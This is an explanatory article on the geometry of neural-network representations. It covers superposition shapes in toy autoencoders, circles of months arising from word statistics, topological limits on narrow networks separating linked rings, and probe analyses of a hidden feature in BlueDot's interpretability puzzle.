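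Without the ReLU, the best such network keeps the principal components and gains nothing by storing extra features. With the ReLU, the best arrangement depends on sparsity. When Elhage and colleagues trained a two-unit network on five dense features of varying importance, it put the two most important at a right angle and dropped the other three. In a larger network, as the features became sparser, the network stored extra features first in antipodal pairs, whose vectors point in opposite directions, and then in other shapes. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions.

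A simplified calculation shows why sparsity has this effect. Suppose that every feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p.

If two features each have their own axis, the network reproduces both perfectly. For the other three, it does best by always outputting p, so the expected error is 3p(1 − p).

Two antipodal pairs store four features and leave out one. If only one member of a pair is active, the other's output is −1 before the ReLU, which sets it to 0. If both are active, their vectors cancel, and the network returns 0 for each. The expected error is 4p² for the two pairs plus p(1 − p) for the missing feature.

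A pentagon stores all five, but it makes mistakes whenever two or more are active.

| How often each feature is active | Two on separate axes | Two antipodal pairs | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Of these three arrangements, separate axes have the lowest error when p is above one third, and the pentagon has the lowest when p is below about 13%. In between, the antipodal pairs are best.

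### How the pentagon works, and when it fails

In this example, features A to E sit in order around the pentagon. Neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.309, and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.809. Each vector has a squared length of 1.447, and each bias is −0.447.

If only A is active, its output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The outputs for its neighbours B and E are 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0. For C and D, the sum is −1.171 − 0.447, which is negative, so the ReLU returns 0. The network recovers all five values exactly from two numbers. The bias cancels the overlap between neighbours, and the longer vectors make up for what the bias subtracts from the active feature's output.

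With two active features, the outputs depend on whether they are neighbours:

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

When neighbours are active together, they reinforce each other, so the network exaggerates both. The error is much worse for A and C, whose vectors largely cancel. What remains points towards B, so the output omits both active features and includes one that is absent. The arrangement works only because features are rarely active together. When each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together in 2.3% of inputs, compared with 26% when each is active 20% of the time.

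The exact recovery also depends on active features having the value 1. With these weights, the network outputs 0.28 for a lone feature of value 0.5, and 0 for anything below about 0.31. Elhage and colleagues used features that take all values between 0 and 1, so a smaller bias works better. They report that their networks had a slight negative bias and longer vectors to compensate.

### Neighbours with nothing in common

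The features in this experiment are independent, equally important and equally sparse, so all 12 possible orders around the pentagon give the same loss. Training therefore put A next to B by chance. The pentagon itself results from the sparsity of the features, the squared error, the ReLU and a layer too small to give every feature its own axis. With five units, the network could put all the features at right angles, and the pentagon would have no advantage.

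An uneven pentagon need not reflect any relation between features either. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more frequent, the others moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Eventually the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature at the origin. Because gradient descent has difficulty finding the best arrangement in two dimensions, the researchers trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. A single run might therefore show a different shape.

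Similar shapes can appear in larger layers if the features outnumber the units. With 400 features and 30 units, Elhage and colleagues found that features tended to split into small groups, each with a few dimensions to itself. The groups included antipodal pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The researchers say this geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and think at least some of it is probably specific to their toy model.

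They also tried features that are not independent. In one experiment, six features formed three pairs whose members were always active together. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, each pair gradually merged into a single direction, its principal component. In a larger layer, correlated features tended to lie at nearly right angles to one another. A feature's position can therefore reflect which others it occurs with if the layer is too small to keep them at nearly right angles.

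### Words that help to reconstruct one another

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing very common words such as prepositions. Each input records, with a 1 or a 0, whether each word appears in a stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, so word order and counts are lost. They trained on about 1.6 million such inputs, and the layer had between a few hundred and about a thousand units.

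Interference is always a source of error in the pentagon, but Prieto and colleagues show that it can be useful when features are correlated. Suppose two words always appear together and a single unit must store both. If each has a weight of 0.707, the output for each word is half its own value plus half the other's. Both outputs are correct whether the words are present or absent, even without a ReLU.

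The squared weights in this example sum to 1, whereas storing each word at full strength requires a sum of 2. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, projecting onto the best 200 dimensions gives a sum of 200, whereas giving every word a vector of length 1 and relying on the ReLU to remove the interference gives 10,000. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, therefore favours the solution that exploits correlations.

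Real words are only partly predictable from one another, so the network combines both methods. "Beatles" is too rare to get its own direction. When it was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In ordinary inputs, the network accounted for more than half of the variation in whether the word was present, because related words such as the band members' surnames added to the output for "Beatles". The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation inputs that contained "Beatles". When related words appeared without it, the negative bias and the ReLU kept that output low.

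Months that are close in the calendar appear together more often in the data, so January appears with February and December more often than with August. The twelve months' entries in the data form a circle when plotted on their first two principal components, even before any training. Prieto and colleagues plotted the month vectors of a trained network with 1,000 units in the same way and also found a circle. The vectors for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months in which people tend to mention them. "December" therefore helped to reconstruct "Christmas", but when all twelve months were present, their contributions nearly cancelled.

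The plot of the circle is a fitted two-dimensional projection of a 1,000-dimensional arrangement. A linear decoder that used the whole code accounted for 98% of the variation in the month words. Two coordinates could not do this unless the months were almost completely predictable from one another, so much of what distinguishes the months must lie outside the plane of the circle.

### How width and weight decay change the arrangement

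Prieto and colleagues varied the width more systematically, using artificial data with twelve features whose correlations depended only on their distance around a ring. With fewer than six units, the network arranged the features in the ring given by the leading principal components, as a linear autoencoder does. With six to ten units, it arranged them in antipodal pairs. With twelve, every feature had its own direction and the ring disappeared.

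The change at six units makes sense, because six antipodal pairs can hold twelve features in six dimensions. A pair fails only when both members are active. With the default settings that Prieto and colleagues list, each month is active in about 36% of inputs, but months on opposite sides of the ring are active together in only about 0.5%, compared with about 13% if they were independent. Antipodal pairs can therefore work well even though individual features are not very sparse.

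In the networks trained on Wikipedia text, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the layer had 200 units. Verbs, proper names and sports formed separate groups, and the science words split further into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 units but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They identified the clusters from UMAP plots, which can exaggerate the separation between groups. Two other plotting methods also showed the clusters, though one of them was t-SNE, which can exaggerate separation too.

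Different groups of words lose this structure at different widths. As the layer grew wider, the months approached right angles to one another while the first ten Roman numerals still lay in order. The researchers attribute the difference to word frequency, because giving a common word its own direction reduces the loss more than giving a rare word one. A plot of one group of words at one width therefore cannot show how the network arranges its other words.

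Words that the network represented poorly, accounting for less than 30% of their variation, still clustered by meaning. The network had placed them with the words they usually accompany, but its output did not reliably show whether they were present.

These results do not depend on Wikipedia. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the days of the week formed a circle. A two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also produced clusters and a circle of months. Its task, reporting which words had appeared so far, was much closer to the autoencoder's task than to next-word prediction.

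### Circles that come from the task

Circles can also form without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Here 112 + 1 gives 0, so the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once across the training and validation sets, so no numbers occurred together unusually often. The network still learned a vector for each number that contained sines and cosines, which form circles when plotted against each other.

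Prieto and colleagues say that such a network encodes values, while the word network encodes the presence or absence of separate things. In a value code, each position along a direction has its own meaning, like a coordinate on a map. They trained another network to say whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another, or in an intermediate direction. Linear probes accurately recovered the cities' coordinates from the network's city vectors, including those of cities not used to fit the probes.

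They also tested whether the networks used these values, by removing either the value-coding directions or everything else:

| What the researchers kept | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on city directions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100.00% | 97.94% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.99% | 93.16% |
| Everything except those directions | 3.11% | 22.43% |

Both networks rely mainly on these values, according to this causal test. In the pentagon, by contrast, a code halfway between A and B would not represent an intermediate feature.

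### Curved shapes in large language models

Researchers have found many orderly shapes in large language models, even though these models have no layers of only two or three units. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists loops for days and months, smooth curves for historical years, and a curve for the number of characters so far in a line of text. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes an automated search of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose layers have thousands of units. Among other shapes, the search found a curve of temperatures from cold weather to extreme heat.

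The pentagon mechanism alone cannot explain why the months form a circle in calendar order. If the features were independent, all of the nearly 20 million ways to order twelve months around a ring would be equally good. Calendar order requires the months to be related to one another, as they are in text.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out how this happens in word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from which words appear near one another. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur close together, these models learn the strongest patterns in a table with the entries

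Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 if they appear together twice as often as that. Karkada and colleagues found that the entry for two months depends mainly on the time between them. The strongest patterns are therefore waves around the year, and the slowest wave produces the circle of months. Saxe and colleagues' linear networks showed the same kind of waves when trained on items in a ring. For historical years, which do not wrap around, the same argument gives an open curve with ripples.

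This proof assumes an embedding with enough dimensions to hold the whole table, so it does not rely on compression. The predicted shapes also match the internal activations of large language models. A circle of months can therefore form without a narrow layer, although Prieto and colleagues found in experiments that limited width or weight decay can keep such a circle from fading.

A two-dimensional plot also makes the loop of months look flatter than it is. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. For twelve evenly spaced months, the wave that completes two cycles a year therefore has at least half the amplitude of the wave that completes one, and the plane of the circle holds at most about 63% of the variance between the months. The rest lies in other dimensions and bends the loop out of the plane. Prieto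 and colleagues saw such a ripple in the third principal component of their month vectors.

When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, the circle of months survived in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season. If January and February both tend to appear near "snow", the embedding can place them together even if no text mentions both. Because so many words share the seasonal pattern, it is among the strongest in the table, and a small layer keeps it.

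Word statistics do not obviously explain every shape. Goodfire also reports a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", running from "door" through "car" to "wire". There is little reason to expect such words in the same paragraph, except in verse. The character count is probably closer to the addition task, since a model can use it to predict where a line will break. A model could also use a circle of months to calculate, for example, which month comes five months after November. The circle might still have come from the statistics of text, even if the model later uses it for arithmetic.

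Researchers disagree about what these shapes imply. Goodfire takes them as evidence that networks often do not represent concepts as straight directions. Sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool, describe activations as sums of a few directions, and Goodfire found that they split a curve among many directions. In Llama, for example, separate directions covered the cold and hot ends of the temperature curve. Prieto and colleagues reply that a circle of months can arise without a new kind of feature, from twelve ordinary directions, one per month, whose angles reflect how often the months occur together.

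Tests of the shape alone may not settle whether a circle is one feature or several. *Notes on Geometry Papers* summarises two tests that Engels and colleagues (2024) applied to groups of directions in GPT-2. One checks whether some choice of axes makes the coordinates independent, and the other whether one direction goes unused most of the time. Most groups looked like mixtures of simpler features, but the circle of weekdays did not. However, seven separate weekday features with vectors in a ring would give the same result if only one was active at a time, because knowing one coordinate of a point would still narrow down the other.

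The search method also affects which features are found. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes a method that looks for groups of directions instead of single ones. Most concepts it found in an image model used only two to four dimensions. This low number is informative because each group allowed up to 16. But the method was designed to find features with several dimensions, so its results are weaker evidence that single directions are the wrong description. The results also come from vision models and may not carry over to language.

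Editing the activations would provide better evidence. Goodfire did this in a small model trained to predict images of a car in a valley, where the activations for different car positions formed a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted image. Moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images or made the car jump. In a language model, researchers could similarly move an activation around the circle from January to February. The points in between should act like dates from mid-January to mid-February if the circle encodes time of year, but more like a mixture of the two words if it consists of twelve separate features.

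## Networks confined to three dimensions

A circle of months in a large language model lies in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a flat plot leaves out nearly all of them. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, avoided this problem by giving every layer of their main networks three units. These networks have no bottleneck in the usual sense, because no layer is narrower than its neighbours, but they could plot every layer exactly and follow how the data change shape. Fixing the width also let Ren and Lim compare other design choices, whose effects extra width can hide.

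### A disc inside a ring

*Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (Olah, 2014) describes a two-dimensional dataset in which one class fills a disc of radius 1/3 around the origin and the other fills a ring between radii 2/3 and 1. No straight line separates the two classes, so a classifier with linear scores cannot classify every point correctly.

No continuous, invertible map of the plane can make the disc and the ring around it separable by a line. The ring contains a circle that every path from the disc's centre to somewhere far away must cross, and this remains true after the map. If a line separated the classes after the map, the circle would lie entirely on one side and the centre on the other. A path could then run from the centre straight away from the line forever without meeting the circle, which is a contradiction.

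With a third coordinate, z = x² + y², the plane z = 1/4 separates the disc from the ring, because z is at most 1/9 on the disc and at least 4/9 on the ring. Seen from above, the disc still appears to be inside the ring. A flat view of a wider layer can therefore show one class enclosing another even though a plane separates them, which matters for the inner and outer classes of the BlueDot puzzle in the next section.

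Folding the plane also works, and it doesn't require a third coordinate. If we replace x and y with their absolute values, every point ends up in the upper right quarter of the plane. The sum x + y is then at most 0.47 on the disc and at least 0.67 on the ring, so the line x + y = 0.5 separates them.

### Two interlocked rings

The corresponding problem in three dimensions uses two interlocked rings. Ring A is the flat circle (cos t, sin t, 0) around the origin. Ring B is the upright circle (0, 1 + cos s, sin s) around (0, 1, 0).

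The linking number counts how often one ring winds through the other. We can find it by stretching a flat disc across ring A and counting the times ring B passes through it, adding 1 for one direction and subtracting 1 for the other. Ring B crosses the plane of ring A at (0, 0, 0), which is inside the disc, and at (0, 2, 0), which is outside. The linking number is therefore 1 or −1, depending on which way we travel round each ring.

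If we slide ring B two units along the y axis, both crossings end up outside the disc and the linking number is 0, but on the way ring B touches ring A at (0, 1, 0). The linking number is a whole number and cannot change gradually, so it stays the same until the rings touch.

This number describes how the rings lie relative to each other, not the shape of either one. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, earlier studied how trained networks change properties of the data's own shape, such as how many separate pieces and holes it has.

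### Why linked classes cannot have separate convex regions

A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Linear scores give each class a convex region, like the wedges in the two-unit digit classifiers, and these regions don't overlap. Ring A includes (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), so any convex region that contains ring A also contains their midpoint, (0, 0, 0). But that point is on ring B, so the rings cannot lie in separate convex regions.

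The same is true of any linked pair, however bent. If each ring had its own convex region, each could shrink to a point along straight lines without leaving that region. The rings would never touch, so their linking number would not change. But two separate points have a linking number of 0. Some layer must therefore unlink the classes before linear scores can separate them.

### What narrow layers cannot do

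Ren and Lim proved that a plain network with three units per layer, however many layers it has, cannot unlink the rings and keep them apart if its activation functions are continuous and monotonic. A monotonic function never switches between rising and falling. ReLU, the logistic function and tanh are all monotonic. The proof considers each kind of step such a network can take.

An invertible linear step stretches, rotates or reflects the whole space, so two linked rings, A and B, stay linked. A linear step that erases a direction makes the rings collide, meaning that it sends some point of A and some point of B to the same place. This follows because sliding B along the erased direction before the step doesn't change where the step sends it. If B touched A while sliding, the rings would therefore collide even without the slide. B must touch A at some point, because it can slide far enough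 to be completely clear of A, and linked rings can't be separated without touching. Once two points have been sent to the same place, no later layer can separate them.

A monotonic activation can be treated as a gradual movement of every coordinate from its old value to its new one. For example, ReLU sends both −2 and −1 to 0, and halfway there they are at −1 and −0.5. The order of two values never reverses during the movement, so two points can meet only at the end, if the activation gives them the same position. The rings therefore either collide or keep the absolute value of their linking number. Since ReLU is not invertible, this part of the result shows that losing invertibility is not enough to unlink the rings.

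The absolute value reverses the order of some points. It sends −2 to 2 and leaves 1 where it is, so a coordinate that we imagine sliding from −2 to 2 passes 1 on the way. Points can pass through each other during this imagined movement and still end up apart, so the linking number can change.

Ren and Lim extended the theorem to linked pairs in other dimensions, with the disc and ring as the two-dimensional case. Networks built to be continuous and invertible throughout, such as normalizing flows, also preserve linking numbers at any depth.

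### How to unlink the rings

The simplest way is to fold, replacing y with |y|. This leaves ring B unchanged and folds ring A into a half-circle that runs from (1, 0, 0) through (0, 1, 0) to (−1, 0, 0). The half-circle can shrink along itself to a point without touching ring B, so a single fold reduces the linking number to 0.

No plane separates the classes yet, because (0, 1, 0) is now on ring A and midway between two points on ring B. Ren and Lim's construction next replaces y with 1 − y and folds all three coordinates. Then y + z − x is at most 0 on ring A and at least 1 on ring B, so a plane can separate them.

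Some common activation functions can fold without any additions. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, turns −3 into about −0.004, −0.75 into about −0.17 and 0 into 0, so it falls before it rises. A network can use this to fold data by scaling a coordinate so that the data lie on both sides of the lowest point.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and networks built from such layers are called residual networks, or ResNets. With a skip connection, ReLU can produce an exact fold, because |x| = x + 2ReLU(−x). For x = −3, this gives −3 + 6 = 3.

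Attention, the step in a transformer that takes weighted averages of its inputs, can also fold. Ren and Lim feed each coordinate in twice, with a different position marker each time. With the weights they choose, the output is x + 1 − S(25x + 3.5), where S is the logistic function. As x rises from −0.27 to −0.01, the output falls from about 0.69 to 0.03, then rises again. The fold is only local, so an earlier step must scale the data to fit it. Their experiments did not test whether training finds such weights.

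A plain ReLU network can also separate the rings if it has a fourth unit per layer. The network can approximate a function that is 0 on ring A and 1 on ring B, and a single cut-off then separates the classes. This computes the label without unlinking the rings in three-dimensional space. In general, data in d dimensions may need d + 1 units per layer, and Ren and Lim cite an earlier proof that d + 1 is always enough to separate classes that don't touch.

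### What trained networks did

To test the theory, Ren and Lim sampled 3,000 points from each of two thickened, interlocked rings and held back a fifth of the points. They trained each kind of three-unit network 30 times at each depth. The table gives the average accuracy on the held-back points, with the best run in brackets.

| Network | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with ReLU | 84.3% (92.8%) | 77.1% (92.5%) | 63.1% (92.6%) |
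| Plain, with GELU | 89.3% (92.9%) | 90.0% (100%) | 91.1% (100%) |
| ReLU with skip connections | 97.5% (100%) | 98.5% (100%) | 97.5% (100%) |

No plain ReLU network exceeded 92.8% at any depth up to 20, whereas some of the other networks reached 100%, as the theory allows. The GELU averages show that training may not find a good fold even when a network is able to fold. The comparison with skip connections isn't perfectly matched, because each residual block contains two layers and Ren and Lim trained those networks with a slightly different algorithm.

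They describe the limit of about 90% as a topological ceiling, but the theorem rules out only perfect accuracy. Olah suggests that a network could get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy by stretching the tangled part very thin and misclassifying only a few points there. This resembles Kvalheim and Sontag's autoencoder, which cut its circles open and made large errors only near the cuts. Olah's network with two hidden units reached 80% on the disc and ring, although it could not fully separate them.

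Topology also cannot explain why the plain ReLU networks got worse with depth. At 20 layers their accuracy averaged 50.3%, no better than guessing. A single plane halfway between the centres of the rings would classify about two-thirds of the points correctly, and a ReLU network of any depth can represent that plane. So the deep networks failed because training did not find even this simple solution.

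The three-unit layers let Ren and Lim see where the plain network went wrong. They followed two linked rings, initially 0.83 apart at their closest points, through the best network of each kind. In the plain ReLU network, the gap shrank to 0.06 after one layer and to zero after two. The GELU network unlinked the rings in its first layer, leaving a gap of 0.11, and later layers widened it to 1.41. With skip connections, the final gap was 3.73. The program reported a linking number of 0 for later layers of the plain ReLU network, but the linking number is meaningless once the rings touch, so the gap must be checked as well.

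They also watched a two-unit residual network learn to separate a disc from a ring. In this case, the first block learned an approximate absolute value, which is the folding mechanism that the theory predicts. Training from several other random starts gave similar folds.

The results were less clear in five dimensions, where Ren and Lim used linked pairs of spheres and five units per layer. With one pair, the best plain ReLU network reached 98.6% accuracy. Ren and Lim suggest that the region where such a network must make mistakes takes up a smaller share of the data in higher dimensions. With ten pairs, the best accuracy was 87.9% for plain ReLU, 85.4% with skip connections and 91.1% with GELU. Skip connections gave no advantage, even though the theorem shows that they allow the same folds.

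### Links in photographs

Ren and Lim also looked for links in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 numbers each. They projected the images onto three principal components, connected neighbouring images of the same class, and searched for linked loops. They repeated this 11 times, and 27 of the 45 pairs of classes were linked in more than 70% of the runs. Classifiers tended to confuse the pairs that were linked more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.48. Linking predicted confusion only slightly better than the average distance between images, which had a correlation of 0.41.

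However, two loops can always be pulled apart in 3,072 dimensions, so the loops found here do not show that the original images contain the kind of obstacle described in the theorem. That obstacle would require linked shapes of much higher dimension. Random three-dimensional projections showed links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, which suggests that projection itself creates many of the links. Ren and Lim acknowledge this possibility and describe the evidence as correlational.

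They also found a small difference between activation functions. In networks without skip connections, the best non-monotonic function beat the best monotonic one by 1.2 percentage points on deer and dogs, which were often linked, but by only 0.1 points on frogs and ships, which were rarely linked. For birds and deer, GELU's advantage over ReLU was largest near a detected link, at 6.5 points. Only 31 test images were that close, so the difference amounts to about two images.

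### Flattening a sphere

The linking theorem assumes that every layer is narrow. A different limit applies to a single two-unit layer, however wide the layers before it. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map from a sphere to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same point. This extends the earlier argument about encoding a circle as one number.

The proof also relies on a whole number that cannot change gradually. Let f be the encoder, and for each point p on the sphere let g(p) = f(p) − f(−p), an arrow in the plane. Suppose no two opposite points share a code, so the arrow never has length zero. Swapping p with its opposite reverses the arrow, so the arrow makes an odd number of half-turns as p moves halfway round the equator. It makes the same number in the same direction on the way back, which gives an odd number of full turns in total. As the equator shrinks over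 the northern hemisphere to the pole, the number of turns cannot change, because the arrow never has length zero. But at the pole the loop is a single point, so the number of turns must be zero. This contradiction shows that two opposite points must share a code.

Folding, skip connections and attention cannot avoid this, because they are all continuous. As with the circle, an autoencoder whose data cover a sphere of radius 1 must therefore reconstruct at least one point with an error of 1 or more. In a plot of the code, some points that are far apart on the sphere must lie on top of each other.

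A classifier may not be affected when opposite points share a code. If the classes are two caps around the north and south poles, the code can include the height above the equator, and this height separates the classes completely. Those opposite points can then both lie on the equator, where there are no data.

### From three units to many

With more units, a network has less need to fold. Ren and Lim trained five-layer ReLU networks on ten linked pairs of spheres in seven dimensions. Average accuracy was 87.9% with seven units per layer, 86.7% with eight, 95.4% with 14 and 99.6% with 35. Eight units per layer are enough in principle to separate the classes, but training needed many more. In similar tests in five dimensions, skip connections and GELU added little once a plain network had 20 units per layer.

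Olah similarly noted in 2014 that such tasks are difficult only because the networks are so narrow. In *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an online discussion of that work, he wrote that after a decade, topology had not helped him much in understanding neural networks.

Narrow layers made the folds easy to observe, but they also prevented the networks from using another dimension instead. A fold in a two-unit residual network is therefore weak evidence that a wide one separates the same data by folding. One could test this by widening the network step by step and checking whether the fold remains and whether removing it still causes errors.

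## A two-dimensional view fitted to a finished network: the BlueDot puzzle

Plotting a wide layer requires choosing which directions to show, and different choices can produce different pictures. In 2026, several people solving an interpretability puzzle chose directions for the same 64-unit layer, so we can compare what they found.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gave participants a small text classifier in its *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. The classifier starts with MiniLM, a pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed and which turns each text into 384 numbers. Five trained layers, with ReLUs between them, turn those numbers into eight separate yes-or-no predictions. The predictions cover the text's sentiment, whether it is a question, and whether it mentions a number, colour, food, country, person or body part.

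The puzzle concerns the third of the five layers, after its ReLU. BlueDot told participants that seven of the features are linear there, meaning that a single direction describes each one. They had to find the remaining feature, explain its geometry, and train their own network with a stranger representation. More than 100 people submitted correct answers. An analysis built around a bottleneck probe won one of the three top prizes.

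### A linear probe that learns nothing

The prize-winner fitted a linear probe for all eight features, using ten random seeds. The probe's accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00 on seven features but only 0.445 on country, where guessing would give about 0.5. The network gets country right 96.4% of the time. Its later layers receive only these 64 activations, so the activations must contain the answer in a form that the linear probe did not detect.

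Another solver compared probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text with the feature than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For country, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and a small nonlinear network had 0.987. For the other features, the AUCs of the two kinds of probe differed by at most 0.001.

A linear probe can fail like this when both classes have the same mean. Suppose that texts mentioning a country lie at −2 and 2 on a line, and other texts lie at −4 and 4, with equal numbers at each point. Predicting a country for everything below 3 would classify three-quarters of the texts correctly, but training with the usual logistic loss does not find that cut-off. In both classes, any slope raises the scores of texts on one side and lowers them on the other, so the loss is lowest when every text gets a probability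 of ½. On real activations, such a probe picks up mostly accidental differences between training texts. Its failure is therefore evidence that the class means nearly coincide, but some flat boundary may still classify texts better than chance.

### Letting a probe choose the plane

The prize-winner first looked for a small set of units by penalising a nonlinear probe for each unit it used. With seven units, the probe predicted country with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for all 64, but seven dimensions are too many to plot.

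Plotting the first principal components gave a shapeless blob, because the other seven features also contribute to the variance. Another solver found that the first two components still carried some information about country, since a curved boundary drawn on them reached an AUC of 0.86. With about 12 components, the AUC rose to 0.99.

The prize-winner then trained a bottleneck probe. A linear map reduces the 64 activations to k numbers, and a small nonlinear network predicts country from those numbers alone. Gradient descent adjusts both parts of the probe, so the linear map learns the directions most useful for predicting country.

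| What the probe can use | Accuracy on country |
|---|---|
| One learned direction | 0.947 |
| Two learned directions | 0.973 |
| All 64 units | 0.967 |

Two directions are enough to match the score from all 64 activations. The slightly higher score in the middle row probably reflects easier training or chance, because two numbers cannot contain more information than the 64 activations they come from.

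### Straightening the picture

The two learned directions met at 61 degrees and had unequal lengths. This skewing distorts the plot without affecting accuracy, as with the code of a linear autoencoder. Even if the lengths were equal, the angle would turn a circle of activations into an ellipse about 1.7 times as long as it is wide.

The prize-winner applied QR orthonormalisation, which does the same job as the Gram–Schmidt procedure, so that distances in the plot would match distances within the plane.

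In the corrected plot, texts that mention a country form four small clumps near the centre, and the other texts lie somewhat further out. Distance from the centre therefore separates texts that mention a country from those that don't, while direction from the centre depends on food and sentiment. From direction alone, the prize-winner could predict food with an accuracy of 0.983 and sentiment with 0.980, but country with only 0.463.

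The one-direction result suggests that the texts are spread unevenly around this dartboard. Suppose the country texts lay evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the other texts evenly around a circle of radius 2. Projected onto any line, a third of the outer texts would fall within the range of the inner ones, and the best rule using one number would be right only 83% of the time. For the rule to reach 94.7%, the outer circle would have to be about six times as wide as the inner one. Since the outer texts in the plot are only somewhat further out than the country texts, they probably lie mainly on two opposite sides.

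### Three descriptions of one arrangement

Other solvers described the same layer without a bullseye. One fitted a quadratic probe, which adds squares and products of coordinates to a linear probe so that its boundary can curve. The probe reached an AUC of 0.973 on eight principal components. The solver broke the fitted formula into independent axes and found one negative coefficient more than three times as large in magnitude as any other. Because of this coefficient, the score for country falls as a text moves away from the middle of that axis in either direction.

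This axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944. It pointed nearly the same way as the direction a linear probe uses for food, with a cosine of 0.87, while no other feature's direction had a cosine above 0.4. The solver then tried the food direction itself, and a text's squared position along it predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. On this reading, the sign of a text's position on the food axis indicates food, and its distance from zero indicates country.

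Another write-up described country as an XOR with food. The XOR of two statements is true when exactly one of them is true. The write-up used the direction that separates country texts from others among texts about food, and multiplied each text's position along it by +1 or −1 depending on whether the text was about food. After this change, a linear probe's accuracy on country rose from 0.43 to 0.93.

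A simplified arrangement with invented coordinates shows how all three descriptions can fit. The horizontal axis is the food axis, and the vertical position depends on sentiment:

| Food | Country | Positions | Distance from centre | Squared food position | Food position × food sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | 2.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Yes | No | (4, 2) and (4, −2) | 4.5 | 16 | 4 |
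| No | Yes | (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) | 2.2 | 4 | 2 |
| No | No | (−4, 2) and (−4, −2) | 4.5 | 16 | 4 |

Each of the last three columns separates the country texts from the others. Both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so a linear probe learns nothing. A point's direction from the centre indicates food and sentiment but not country.

The XOR reading seems to conflict with another result. The solver who found the food axis had checked whether any pair of the other seven labels predicts country through XOR, AND or OR. The best of the 63 combinations (21 pairs, three operations each) matched the country label for only 51.2% of texts, about what chance would produce. Food and country are also independent in the data, with each of the four combinations of the two labels occurring between 365 and 386 times among 1,500 texts.

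The two results are compatible because the XOR combines the food label with a property of the activation, not with a second label. On the food axis of the table, texts without food lie at −4 and −2, with a midpoint of −3, and texts with food lie at 2 and 4, with a midpoint of 3. A text mentions a country if exactly one of two things is true: it mentions food, or it lies to the right of the midpoint of its own food group. The second condition depends on the activation, which the network computes from the whole text, and none of the other labels supplies that condition.

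The readings differ on how many dimensions hold the information about country. The solver with the quadratic probe concluded that all of it lies on the food axis, but the bottleneck probe's error rate had roughly halved, from 5.3% to 2.7%, when it used two learned directions instead of one. So one axis holds most of the information, and a second adds a little. The high AUC of 0.976 does not contradict this, because it would correspond to an accuracy of only about 92% if the scores in both classes were normally distributed with the same spread.

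The same solver had earlier rejected a single centre, because assigning each text to the nearer class mean gave an accuracy of 0.495. This test cannot rule out a bullseye, because a bullseye and the ring around it have the same mean. The length of the activation vector did better, with an AUC of 0.79 once the solver treated texts with shorter vectors as more likely to mention a country. But length measures distance from the point where all units are zero. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so that point lies at the edge of the possible activations, not in the middle of the texts.

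### Where the linear version went

In the XOR write-up, a linear probe predicted country with an accuracy of 0.99 one layer before this one and 0.96 one layer after. The prize-winner traced the loss of linear readability at this layer to the ReLU. Just before the ReLU, 53 of the 64 units have negative values for nearly every text. A linear probe predicts country with an accuracy of 0.981 from those units and 0.476 from the other 11. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which erases the linear representation of country.

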